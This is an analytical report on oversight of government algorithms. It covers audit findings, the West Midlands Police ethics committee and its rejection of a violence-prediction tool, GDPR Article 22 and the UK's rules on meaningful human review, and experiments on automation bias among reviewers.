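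The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that withdrawing an algorithm has drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank, which administers benefits, had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets. According to the Court, staff then have more manual work and get fewer warnings of possible misuse. Stopping a system constrains the agency but does not necessarily leave people better off.

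In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a wider survey. *Netherlands* (2024), from the legal information service DataGuidance, reports that 70 organisations listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were still experimental. Most organisations had no more than three systems, while the police had 23. These numbers depend on what the organisations chose to report. The Court also warned that the EU's AI Act gives agencies an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk.

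The Netherlands Court of Audit now examines a few algorithms each year as part of its regular audit of government accounts. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, put the number at three a year and said the organisations concerned already knew they had been selected. For the 2025 accounts, the Court chose algorithms at customs and the police, and its May 2026 report on the Justice ministry has a section on a police algorithm called iTrechter. Regular audits give agencies a reason to keep their files in order, but with only three algorithms examined a year, most systems will probably go unexamined for a long time.

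### Good paperwork and good results

Most of this work tests whether an agency followed a procedure, which is reasonable because an agency that cannot produce an assessment cannot show that it considered the risks. But perfect documents don't guarantee that a model treats people fairly, and a model can work well without any. During its design, the tax office's main expenses model raised the share of selected cases that contained wrong claims by 19 percentage points over the older method, although nobody had yet done an ethics assessment.

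Figures on results can mislead too. In July 2024 the tax office reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60% for two of its expenses models, meaning that officials adjusted at least one claim in almost every case they closed. The regular reports did not compare these rates with those from before the models, so they can't show an improvement. The rates also leave out incorrect claims that the models missed. A very high rate could reflect automation bias, if officials tended to agree with the model. To rule that out, an auditor would have to give a sample of the cases to officials who didn't know the model's predictions.

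The head of the Australian audit office wrote in the 2025 report that the office would keep focusing on governance while it built the skills to test "more deeply how AI tools operate in practice". Some inspectors already look at how systems perform, as in Queensland's audit of its AI traffic cameras. In the Netherlands, justice ministry inspectors found many errors in the tools that the probation service used to judge whether prisoners were likely to reoffend, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

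### Whether the agencies changed

Audit offices can publish embarrassing findings, but they generally can't order an agency to switch a system off. When an agency agrees to a recommendation, someone also has to check that the agency carries it out.

The two New South Wales reports come closest to a follow-up, and they suggest slow progress. In 2025 the auditor recommended that agencies adopt an AI policy and create a central inventory. A year later, only five of the ten agencies examined had their own policy, and four registers were incomplete. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 group was smaller and the auditors may have finished some work before the June deadline. But the auditors chose the ten partly for their heavy use of AI, so one would expect these agencies to be ahead of the rest. The auditor has asked that by 30 June 2027 agencies assess every AI system that requires it, and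 plans a separate audit of how agencies use AI.

State agencies are often slow to fix other problems too. Across all subjects in the 2026 report, 42% of findings were repeats from earlier years, up from 33% the year before. Many of these concerned basic IT controls, which AI systems also depend on.

The Netherlands Court of Audit makes follow-up easier for outsiders. Its annual report, *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025*, refers readers to a public list of completed and open recommendations. Elsewhere, a reader may have to ask the agency directly. For the Australian tax office, the most useful request would be for the approval dates of the assessments that the 32 models lacked in August 2024, and a list of any models that staff changed or withdrew as a result of those assessments.

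## Judging an ethics committee by its powers and its record

An ethics committee that never meets, like the Australian tax office's review panel, is easy to judge. Most committees do meet and give advice, and it is harder to find out whether any system changed as a result. Some agencies have no committee. The UK Government's *AI governance* guidance says that teams "can include an ethics committee" if their circumstances call for one, and assigns project oversight to a separate AI governance board.

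### Six questions about a committee's powers

1. Does a project have to go to the committee? If officials choose what to send, they can hold back the projects most likely to cause trouble.
2. When does the committee see it? Early on, the team can still change the design cheaply, but there are no test results to discuss. Later there are results, but the agency may have signed a contract and announced a date. A committee ideally sees a project at both points and again when it is in use.
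3. What can the members read? If they get only a briefing paper, they depend on the team's own description. They also need the test data, the legal advice and any contract that limits access to a vendor's system.
4. Who appoints the members, pays for the staff and can close the committee down?
5. Does the committee publish its advice?
6. Does the agency have to answer? An agency that must give written reasons finds it harder to ignore advice quietly.

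These questions are about formal powers, but a committee can have more or less influence than its powers suggest. In the best-documented example, a police committee in England had almost no formal powers but still seems to have changed several systems.

### How the West Midlands committee works

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build predictive and analytical tools. In 2019 the local police and crime commissioner (PCC), an elected politician who oversees the force, set up a data ethics committee to advise on them. Its members are volunteers with backgrounds in law, data science, ethics and community work. It meets about every three months and publishes most of its papers and minutes.

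The committee can advise supporting a project, supporting it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information or advise on whether to continue a project already under way. The chief constable, who runs the force, makes the decision. The PCC's office provides the secretariat, and the committee has "no independent existence, budget or powers", according to Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*.

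Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, has written much of the research on the committee and chaired it from the start. In her 2022 paper, *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, she admits that a chair may be too supportive of the process. The 2024 study drew on interviews with ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. Oswald led it, but other members of the team did the interviews and the analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory*. The study includes enough criticism of the committee to be useful, though its favourable findings are worth checking against the minutes.

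On the six questions, the committee does well only on publication. It "can only review what is given to it", as Oswald puts it, and cannot demand information or start an investigation. Its existence also depends on politics. In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would abolish PCCs in 2028, so the committee will need a new host. Senior officers' attendance has also been uncertain. In March 2024 the chair asked whether a senior police representative would come to future meetings, and the committee decided to propose this to the force (West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024)).

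### What ended the violence prediction tool

The committee's best-known case is Most Serious Violence, a tool from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), which West Midlands Police led for several forces with money from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The tool was meant to predict which people already known to the police were likely to commit their first serious violent offence in the next 24 months (West Midlands Police (2019)). *NDAS An overview* (2019), West Midlands Police's slides for the November 2019 meeting, gave the tool's precision as 73%, meaning that its prediction should have been correct for 73 of every 100 people it flagged.

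That figure did not hold up, because the project team found coding errors that made the tool unviable. The committee knew about the errors by March 2020. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a table of members' comments and the police replies of May 2020, includes one member's remark that the errors could have led to people being sanctioned without a reasonable basis. The committee asked for more information and advised the team to check whether police data could support this kind of prediction at all.

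The team came back on 1 July 2020 with a redesigned tool. It listed the 100 people at highest risk, and officers would need their own justification before acting on a name. Its precision was 38% at best, according to Oswald. A member complained that the project was "being pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. The committee then voted unanimously to advise rejection (West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020)). It said, as it had more than once before, that the team had not shown how the tool improved on current practice, why its accuracy was good enough, or how the police would avoid injustice to young people.

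The tool never went into use. West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), the project team's paper for the committee's November 2021 meeting, said the tool was "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics". It gave the same reason for pausing a tool that predicted which employees would take long-term sick leave. The team offered the committee a different violent crime tool, a dashboard of current information with no predictive modelling.

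Oswald and colleagues later wrote that the project stopped partly because of the committee's concerns, and that the coding error came to light afterwards. One police interviewee remembered it the same way. But the 2020 documents show that the committee knew of the error at least three months before it voted to reject the tool. The interviewee may have been thinking of earlier objections, since members had warned about the risks before the error emerged.

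A technical fault, which the team found itself, ended the first version. The committee's rejection came before the second version ended and probably contributed to its end. The team clearly wanted to go on and had rebuilt the tool after the error. But the record contains no decision by the force that cites the committee's advice. The reason the team gave in 2021 fits the committee's doubts about predicting violence, but the team also paused the sick leave tool, which suggests a wider retreat from predictions about individuals.

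### Advice that changed a design, and advice that didn't

The strongest evidence of influence concerns the lab's Integrated Offender Management model, which estimates the probability that a known offender will move on to high-harm crime within two years. Committee members worried about its use of stop-and-search records, because police stop some ethnic groups more often than others. The lab removed the records of searches that found nothing. Oswald and colleagues confirmed this from the briefing papers, and a police interviewee said the model had not become less accurate. This meets the test of a materially changed system, because the model's input data changed after an objection.

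The new chatbot for the force's non-emergency phone line seems to be a similar case. After panel members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a real person, and redesigned the chatbot so that callers could bypass it and reach a human. This account of the panel's success comes from its sponsor, West Midlands PCC, in the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* (the committee has since changed its name).

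The police have also turned requests down. In the May 2020 replies, they refused to guarantee that information from a tool for finding victims of modern slavery would never reach immigration enforcement, arguing that a theoretical risk to a victim was no reason to give up a tool that could find others. They also saw no benefit in legal advice from outside the force's own legal service. The committee still supported the tool with minor amendments.

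The committee may have let some problems pass without comment. When the lab measured the offender model's performance between September 2021 and April 2022, its accuracy was 92%, but its precision was only 38%, meaning that most of the people it flagged were flagged wrongly. The high accuracy means little, because most offenders never move on to high-harm crime. The lab presented its evaluation in November 2022, and Oswald and colleagues found nothing in the minutes of that meeting or later ones about the fall in precision. The members did question the evaluation's proposal to add data on people whom the police suspected but had not charged, and they were still discussing it in June 2024.

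The committee is weakest after a system launches. There is no fixed procedure for bringing a live system back for review, and no public document systematically records whether the force followed the committee's advice on each project. One member said there was a "tiny chance" that projects were going ahead without the committee's knowledge, and another could not tell whether its work was more than "tick-box compliance". In a letter to the government, Oswald (2023) asked for review to be built into the development and purchase of AI, with proper resources and support from senior leaders.

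### New York City's task force

A committee created by law can be weaker than one with no legal basis. In 2017 New York City council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, penalties or policing. The council passed a milder measure, Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force to recommend how the city should oversee its automated decision systems. In May 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the task force's members, who included officials, academics and advocates.

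The law called for recommendations on questions such as how people could get an explanation of a decision and how the city could detect unfair treatment. But it did not require agencies to follow the recommendations, or anyone to disclose information that was proprietary or might interfere with law enforcement.

In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that the city had not given the task force the information about real systems that members had requested. Officials raised legal and security concerns about disclosure. "Automated decision system" was also hard to define, since a broad reading could include an ordinary spreadsheet. But members could hardly decide which systems to include without looking at examples.

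The task force's November 2019 report recommended general principles and a central office to manage algorithms, but did not evaluate particular systems. De Blasio created a post for an algorithms officer the day the report was published, and the next mayor's administration ended it in 2022. That year another city law began to require agencies to report their algorithmic tools annually, which gave the council some of the information the task force had requested but not obtained.

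Unlike the West Midlands committee, the task force never had particular proposals to advise on, so it had no refusals or design changes to count. The fairest measure of its work is what the city did with its recommendations. The post of algorithms officer was short-lived, which suggests that the task force had little lasting effect.

### The UK's Responsible AI Advisory Panel

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which helps departments build online services, has a newer body, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel first met in early March 2026 and again in June. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, runs Connected by Data, which works on how communities can influence the use of data. Tennison's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) describes the panel as a pilot that is still working out what kind of advice is useful.

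The panel can advise individual projects, ministers (for example on transparency and on buying AI), and the team that promotes responsible AI across the public sector. The panel had begun to work with the developers of Gov Voice, a reusable AI tool for government services, and with programmes exploring AI tutors for school pupils. Its members had already noticed that a chatbot is hard to test when a public body has no set of questions with good answers to compare it against.

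Tennison acknowledges that the panel "is not a governance body" and cannot provide assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly. The update mentions no duty on departments to send projects to the panel or respond to its advice. A meeting with the panel is therefore not proof that a department's system is safe.

The panel planned to keep experimenting for the rest of 2026 and to publish an independent report at the end of its first term. That report will be much more useful if it lists the projects the panel saw, the advice it gave and what each team changed. Early engagement gives the panel a good chance to influence designs but makes that influence hard to trace, because a team may not yet have written down the design that the panel persuaded it to change.

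### Scoring the record

An outsider can score any committee that reviews proposals by counting five things:

- **Seen:** how many proposals the committee reviewed, compared with the number of systems the agency launched.
- **Approved:** how many it accepted as presented.
- **Changed:** how many launched with different data, features or rules of use because of its advice. A longer briefing paper does not count.
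- **Refused:** how many it advised against.
- **Launched against advice:** how many went ahead after a refusal, or without the changes the committee wanted.

A table of the committee's decisions needs separate columns for requests for more information that still await final advice and for projects that the agency withdraws. The West Midlands meeting of 1 July 2020 shows why the later outcome matters as much as the vote.

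| Project | Advice in July 2020 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Link between community tensions and violence | None needed | The lab had already dropped it because the data could not predict violence |
| Knife crime forecasts by area | More information | In trial use by 2023 |
| Violence forecasts by area | More information | In trial use by 2023 |
| Demand from mental health incidents | More information | Not live in 2024 |
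| Networks that exploit people to deal drugs | Major amendments | Has to be traced through later minutes |
| Finding modern slavery | Minor amendments | Had the committee's support for launch by November 2021 |
| Finding organised exploitation | Major amendments | Still a proof of concept in November 2021 |
| Most Serious Violence | Reject | Paused by November 2021 |

The committee approved none of the eight as presented. It asked for amendments to three, wanted more information on three and refused one. The forecasts show that a single vote can settle little, even when a committee seems strict. West Midlands Police (2023) evaluated two four-week forecasting tools that appear to be the same projects, and reported that the tools had helped to decide where to send a task force of 26 officers. The average error of the knife crime forecasts was 18% lower than that of the traditional hotspot method.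 Members had asked in 2020 how the lab would check for bias and whether the forecasts would lead to aggressive policing. Finding out whether the police launched the tools against advice requires checking the later minutes for answers to those questions.

Scoring a committee also requires a list of systems from a source other than the committee. In December 2025 West Midlands Police said in reply to an information request that it was using four machine learning models. A reader could search the minutes for each of them. If one never appears, the committee's record on the other three is not evidence about that model.

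### What few refusals can mean

A committee that hardly ever refuses may be weak, or it may see only good proposals, and the number of refusals can't show which. The New South Wales review committee, for example, would look passive if judged only by its refusals, because it asked for changes instead.

A committee may approve every project because the proposals are excellent or because it is passive. If the first and final versions of the approved projects are nearly identical, either explanation is possible, and the questions in the minutes should help to show which is right. Obvious faults found after launch, such as missing tests, suggest that the committee approved too easily. A perfect approval record also means little if officials don't send the committee their riskiest work, for example if it reviews tools that summarise meetings but not those that detect fraud.

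A committee may improve proposals before they reach it. A lab interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that staff warned coworkers when they were unwilling to put a proposal to the committee in its current form. Emails and early drafts might show this influence. An auditor with enough access could also test the committee directly by giving it an old proposal with a known flaw, without the project's name, to see whether members find the flaw.

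A refusal can also overstate a committee's influence if the agency had already lost interest in the project. That seems unlikely for the July 2020 vote, because the team had just rebuilt the tool.

### Legitimacy without control

Critics of these committees argue that they give agencies a respectable name to cite while leaving them free to do as they like. The West Midlands papers offer some support. Oswald acknowledges that the committee provides "a certain level of validation" for the projects that go ahead. West Midlands PCC used a section of the 2024/25 annual report to name ten organisations whose publications had featured the panel favourably, but did not count how many projects the force had changed, dropped or launched against advice. The committee is also supposed to help earn public trust, but most of the community representatives in the 2024 study didn't know it existed.

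The critics are also right that the force can reject the committee's judgement on the most important questions. A police interviewee complained that members had asked whether police should use drones at all, when the chief constable had already decided to use them. On this view, the committee may discuss how to build a tool but not whether to have one. Some members disagree, and the terms of reference partly support them, because they tell the committee to consider whether each use of data is necessary and proportionate.

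The argument for advisory powers is that advice works best before an agency has decided, when a veto would be a clumsy tool. Stop-and-search records were removed from the offender model without anyone having to stop it. A committee with a veto might also hear less, because a lab that risked losing a project would have good reason to hide its doubts. In July 2020 the lab told the committee that its community tensions model didn't work, and the members praised the lab for saying so.

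This reply is convincing for design choices that require little sacrifice from the agency, but much less so when the advice conflicts with something the agency badly wants. Interviewees differed on how often the police gave way. One police representative could not think of a recommendation that they had simply ignored. Another was annoyed that finished tools sat unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which they did not legally need. That complaint is good evidence of influence because it comes from someone who wanted the committee to have less of it. But this influence depends on habit and personal relationships, and police staff often change jobs after about two years.

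Requiring the agency to reply to the committee's advice would make the committee's influence less fragile without giving it a veto. Before a launch, the agency would publish the advice next to its answer to each point, including the points it rejected. Any reader could then fill in the last column of the table. The requirement would not help the people affected unless someone asked for their views, as Amsterdam did when it consulted welfare clients about its fraud model.

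## What human review can correct: the law and the experiments

An ethics committee may look at a system two or three times, mostly before launch. After that, the people best placed to catch a mistake are the officials who handle individual cases, such as a caseworker who notices that a "high-risk" claimant has simply moved house. In the EU and the UK, data protection law sets conditions for this kind of review. Experiments test whether people who review a machine's advice correct its errors. A reviewer could meet every legal condition and still miss most of the mistakes, so a promise of human oversight needs checking against both the law and the experimental evidence.

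### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of housing support. There are exceptions, for instance when a national law authorises the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could tell an official to click "approve" on every output and then claim that a person had made the decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tried to close it in 2019. It said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. They must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI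 and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a lawyers' summary, adds that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan and sent the score to a bank, which then accepted or refused the application. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Counting only the bank's decision would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows,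 points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The ruling's reasoning could apply to governments too. Suppose a welfare office buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its caseworkers suspend payments to nearly everyone with a high score. The score may then legally count as the decision, even if the caseworkers are formally responsible for making it. A claimant would need evidence of this pattern, because the ruling relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, describes as a factual finding. Figures on how often officials depart from a score are therefore legally relevant.

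Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to tell drivers enough about its automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and 171 French drivers complained. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. A benefits agency does something similar when its software stops payments on suspicion of fraud, but the fine shows only how a regulator treated a private company.

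### The UK's clearer definition and weaker rule

The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose changes in this area took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The statute itself now makes clear that rubber-stamping a decision is not enough. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

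The same Act removed most of the restriction that the definition used to support. Software alone may now make significant decisions about people, except in some cases, mainly those involving especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs considering the bill that the change would remove an existing right for all decisions not using sensitive data. A British agency without meaningful human review may therefore be acting lawfully, provided these safeguards exist.

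The rules for the police and the intelligence services are looser. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision would apparently not count if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

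The ICO published its reading of the new law as a draft in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
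- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks do not count, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The work of the people who designed the system does not count either. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. The ICO's example of adequate involvement is a manager who reviews the attendance data before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness.

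The draft may change. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the final guidance was due in summer 2026, and the statutory code that will build on it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account.

Organisations often misjudge their own human review. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy reports that many had described their tools as support for human decisions. Public bodies may do better, but the finding gives reason to doubt the phrase "decision support" when an agency uses it to exempt a tool from its rules, as Homeland Security does in the US.

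### Conditions an outsider can check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. This requirement does not yet apply. Together with the data protection rules, it suggests six conditions for meaningful human review.

| Condition | Where it comes from | What to ask the agency for |
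|---|---|---|
| Review happens before the decision takes effect | ICO draft | The time of the review and the time of the notice to the person |
| Someone reviews every case | ICO draft | A log with a reviewer for each decision |
| The reviewer sees the facts as well as the score | ICO draft | A copy of the reviewer's screen |
| The reviewer understands how the system fails | ICO draft, AI Act | Training material and the error rates given to staff |
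| The reviewer may disagree without being penalised | ICO in 2019, AI Act | Written instructions and staff targets |
| The reviewer has enough time | Implied by the duty to consider the data | Cases per reviewer per day |

An agency can still have legal duties when a person is properly involved in a decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils written with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that many of the public sector's partly automated decisions fall outside Article 22 but still come under other rules on human review and transparency.

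### Green's survey of 41 policies

Even a reviewer who meets all six conditions may not be able to do the job. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 documents by what they required of the human. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about controversial American tools that assess criminal defendants or children at risk.

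| What the policy requires | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the rule, and most high-stakes government tools already have one |
| Officials who keep their discretion | 14 | Officials tend to override the tool in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients are unlikely to help |

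Green's first finding, which rests on other researchers' evidence, is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. In London, police officers checking the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from the advice of risk assessment tools, usually to detain people whom the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong.

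These failures have a structural cause. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which is often harder than making the original judgement. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

The second finding is that the requirement makes flawed tools look safe. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on the judges' discretion. It also upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be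 good enough to deserve that influence.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the companies behind the software blamed its operators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective made a bad mistake, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives a tool that was usually wrong.

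Green proposes to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. Before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a justification that covers:

1. whether the use is one that no amount of accuracy could make acceptable
2. how much individual judgement the decision needs
3. whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection
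4. whether experiments, first with lay people and then with the agency's own kind of staff, show that reviewers can oversee it and decide better with it

The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve surveillance technology before a department can use it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would reduce human involvement and rely mostly on the algorithm, because too many human interventions could make the results worse.

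The diagnosis is better supported than the claim that people generally fail at oversight, because some of the evidence for that claim depends on a value judgement. A judge who detains more people than the tool advises has made an error only if the tool's balance between liberty and risk is right. The racial disparities are harder to defend. The proposal also has problems, since a small agency may not be able to afford experiments for every tool, and a council vote could legitimise a bad system just as a reviewer can. Still, the fourth question would be worth adding to an ordinary impact assessment, because the agency would have to provide evidence about its reviewers instead of an assurance that they exist.

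### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran one of the largest tests of whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the test's three stages.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work, and simulated a loan by receiving a sum of money and choosing how much to pay back.

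Next, the team trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which cut the accuracy of the lending model from 92% to 85%.

Finally, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model's advice and a third had the generic model's. Participants earned more if the applicants they picked performed well. The team told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

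The professionals chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were far apart. Choosing at random would have matched the model half the time, so the advice had little influence. The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. They also earned no more than colleagues without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. The team did not check the models on separate data, so the models' advantage may be smaller in practice.

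Although the advice had little influence, it was enough to change who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared. With the generic model they discriminated against women, and Italians lost out too. The warning did not prevent this. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias, partly because people tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

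The researchers call the professionals' reluctance to follow the model "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias. They also conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their own preferences. That is harder to reconcile with their finding that personal preferences affected choices about equally with the fair model, with the generic model and with no AI at all. It is safer to conclude that the reviewers' biases and the model's biases both affected the final decision, without cancelling each other out.

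The set-up was artificial. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, the participants were mostly private-sector staff, and nobody told them how their earlier choices had turned out. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. A civil servant may feel a stronger duty to the applicant, but also works under instructions.

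### Automation bias and selective adherence among officials

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. An official might accept a fraud warning about a foreign-born claimant and question the same warning about a neighbour. It differs from automation bias because the official still questions some of the advice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with civil servants. They did not find that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They did find selective adherence in the second experiment, where people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch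 childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated many families as fraudsters, and that may have made them unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the same officials might behave differently in a few years.

These results are compatible with the London findings. Officers matching faces have little information except the images, so the software's confidence may carry a lot of weight. An official with a claimant's whole file has more grounds to disagree, and also more room for prejudice. We therefore can't assume that reviewers in a particular agency trust their software too much, or too little, without looking at how they behave.

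In the experiments, officials and professionals were given a prediction or a recommendation about one person. Many officials now review text drafted by a language model, such as a letter or a summary of a case file, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to that work. A reviewer can judge whether a summary is fluent without opening the file, but has to open it to find out what the summary left out. The evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice is also worrying here, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. An agency could test its reviewers by putting known errors into a sample of drafts and counting how many they find.

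### When review helps

Human review does sometimes work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls about possible child neglect or abuse by estimating how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Green cites a study that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. The staff had full discretion over which calls to investigate. They may also have known things from the call that the score did not reflect, though this is a guess.

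The timing of the advice also seems to matter. Green points to experiments in which people made a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and this improved the results. A disability benefits office could copy the method by having the officer read the file and record a view before seeing the score. This is slower, which may defeat the purpose of the tool in an office with a long backlog. But it also lets an auditor compare each officer's first view with the final decision and see what the score changed.

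Training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. An agency that responds to every criticism with more training is probably overestimating what training can do.

Feedback plausibly helps reviewers, but this is less well tested. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that without it they could not judge their own performance or the model's. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and biases, letting them record why they overrode the system, and monitoring the outcomes of the combined decisions. Feedback is easier to provide for some decisions than for others. A tax inspector learns whether an audit found undeclared income, but a caseworker who refuses a claim may never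 learn that the claimant was entitled to the money.

The experiment did not vary how long people had for each choice, so it can't show the effect of extra time. Requiring enough time for review is still reasonable, because a reviewer with 30 seconds per case cannot read the file.

### What a person adds when accuracy does not improve

Legal scholars have also defended human oversight for reasons other than accuracy. According to a literature review in *Better together*, these include settling liability, providing a procedural safeguard and protecting people's autonomy. These reasons can hold despite the experimental evidence, but each requires more than a reviewer's presence.

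Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. A named caseworker can do that for one refusal. But as the Detroit case shows, the person closest to the decision may have had the least say over the tool, so the official who approved the system should be named too.

A person can also take account of facts that the system does not have, such as that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. The professionals in the Commission's study saw this as their main advantage over AI. But they also thought they were better at judging "soft" qualities such as interview performance, which are easy to judge unfairly. People tend to give more weight to the factors an algorithm highlights, often without noticing. Facts the system lacks are more likely to affect the decision if the agency's form has a field for circumstances that the score leaves out.

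The strongest of these reasons is that people can appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, a review that the affected person can request after a solely automated decision. In an intervention, that person can supply new information, so the reviewer no longer has to spot the machine's error unaided. The experiments did not test this advantage. Under the European guidance that the ICO cites, the reviewer must also have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

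An appeal helps only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. Green notes that many do not, and that the harm may already have happened before the agency responds. A family whose housing benefit stops in March could lose its home before a successful appeal in June. In such cases, the agency could keep paying until the review is complete, which would protect people whether or not the reviewer is good at spotting errors.

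## Measuring human review in a running system: Queensland's traffic cameras

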